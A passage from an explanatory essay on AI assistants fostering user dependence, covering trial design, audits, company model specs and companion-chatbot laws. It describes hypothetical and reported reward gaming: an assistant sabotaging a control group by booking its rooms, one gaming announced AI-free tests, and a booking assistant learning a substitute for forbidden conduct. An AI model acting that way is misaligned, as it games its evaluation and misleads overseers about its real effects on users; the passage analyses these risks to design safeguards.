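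Spillover gives an AI a new way to lower the comparison it is judged against. If a developer rewards a scheduling assistant for how much better its users do than colleagues in a holdout group without it, the assistant gains by booking the rooms those colleagues need. Randomisation makes the groups similar at the start, but it doesn't keep the assistant from affecting both afterwards. The trial therefore has to randomise whole offices or towns, leaving some with no assistant at all. This takes far more people, because 20 offices of 50 workers provide much less information than 1,000 workers assigned individually. It may also be impossible for a product that competes in one national market.

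An assistant can manipulate AI-free tests more simply if it knows when they will happen. It could teach its users intensively the week before and do everything for them the rest of the year, much as the stadium in Baltimore raised its electricity use when it knew an event was coming. Unannounced tests by an outside body would help. It would also help to use the results to audit the assistant without feeding them into its reward, but if a company picks model versions by their audit results, those results still act as a reward.

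### Limit reliance by rule

A rule can forbid an assistant from fostering dependence even when its reward would favour doing so. Some developers have written such guidance for their models. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on respecting real-world ties to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The section discourages language that could contribute to isolation or to emotional reliance on the assistant. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve their skills. Under the constitution, when someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources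 of support.

Anthropic's test fits the earlier finding that letting a skill lapse can leave a worker better off. A ban on all reliance would prevent this and make assistants tiresome to use. However, people who depend on an assistant may endorse their dependence because they are already dependent. Asking what they would have endorsed before they started avoids this problem, but the assistant has to guess the answer unless somebody asked them at the time.

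Lawmakers have concentrated on companion chatbots. Since November 2025, New York has required their operators to remind users at least every three hours of continuous conversation that they are not talking to a human. A California law in force since January 2026 requires similar reminders for users known to be minors, and a suggestion to take a break. China's rules on humanlike AI services took effect in July 2026. Its internet regulator's December 2025 draft barred providers from making dependence or the replacement of social contact a design goal, and called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use.

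A ban on designing for dependence addresses the incentive directly, but a regulator may struggle to prove what a company intended, especially if the company only selected the versions that users returned to most. Reminders are easier to check but may miss the people at risk. The relationship-seeking chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' trial increased reliance slightly through conversations far too short to trigger a reminder. The laws also don't address most loss of skill, because they cover companion chatbots and not assistants that write someone's code or read their scans.

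A rule covers only the conduct that its drafters thought of, and a model may learn a substitute, as Williams and colleagues' booking assistant did. The rule also works against the reward for as long as the reward favours the forbidden conduct. Even so, a law can bind companies that don't want to change their rewards, and it can require them to keep records or admit outside testers. A regulator could ask an AI company which measures it used to choose between versions of its assistant, and how its users performed without the assistant.
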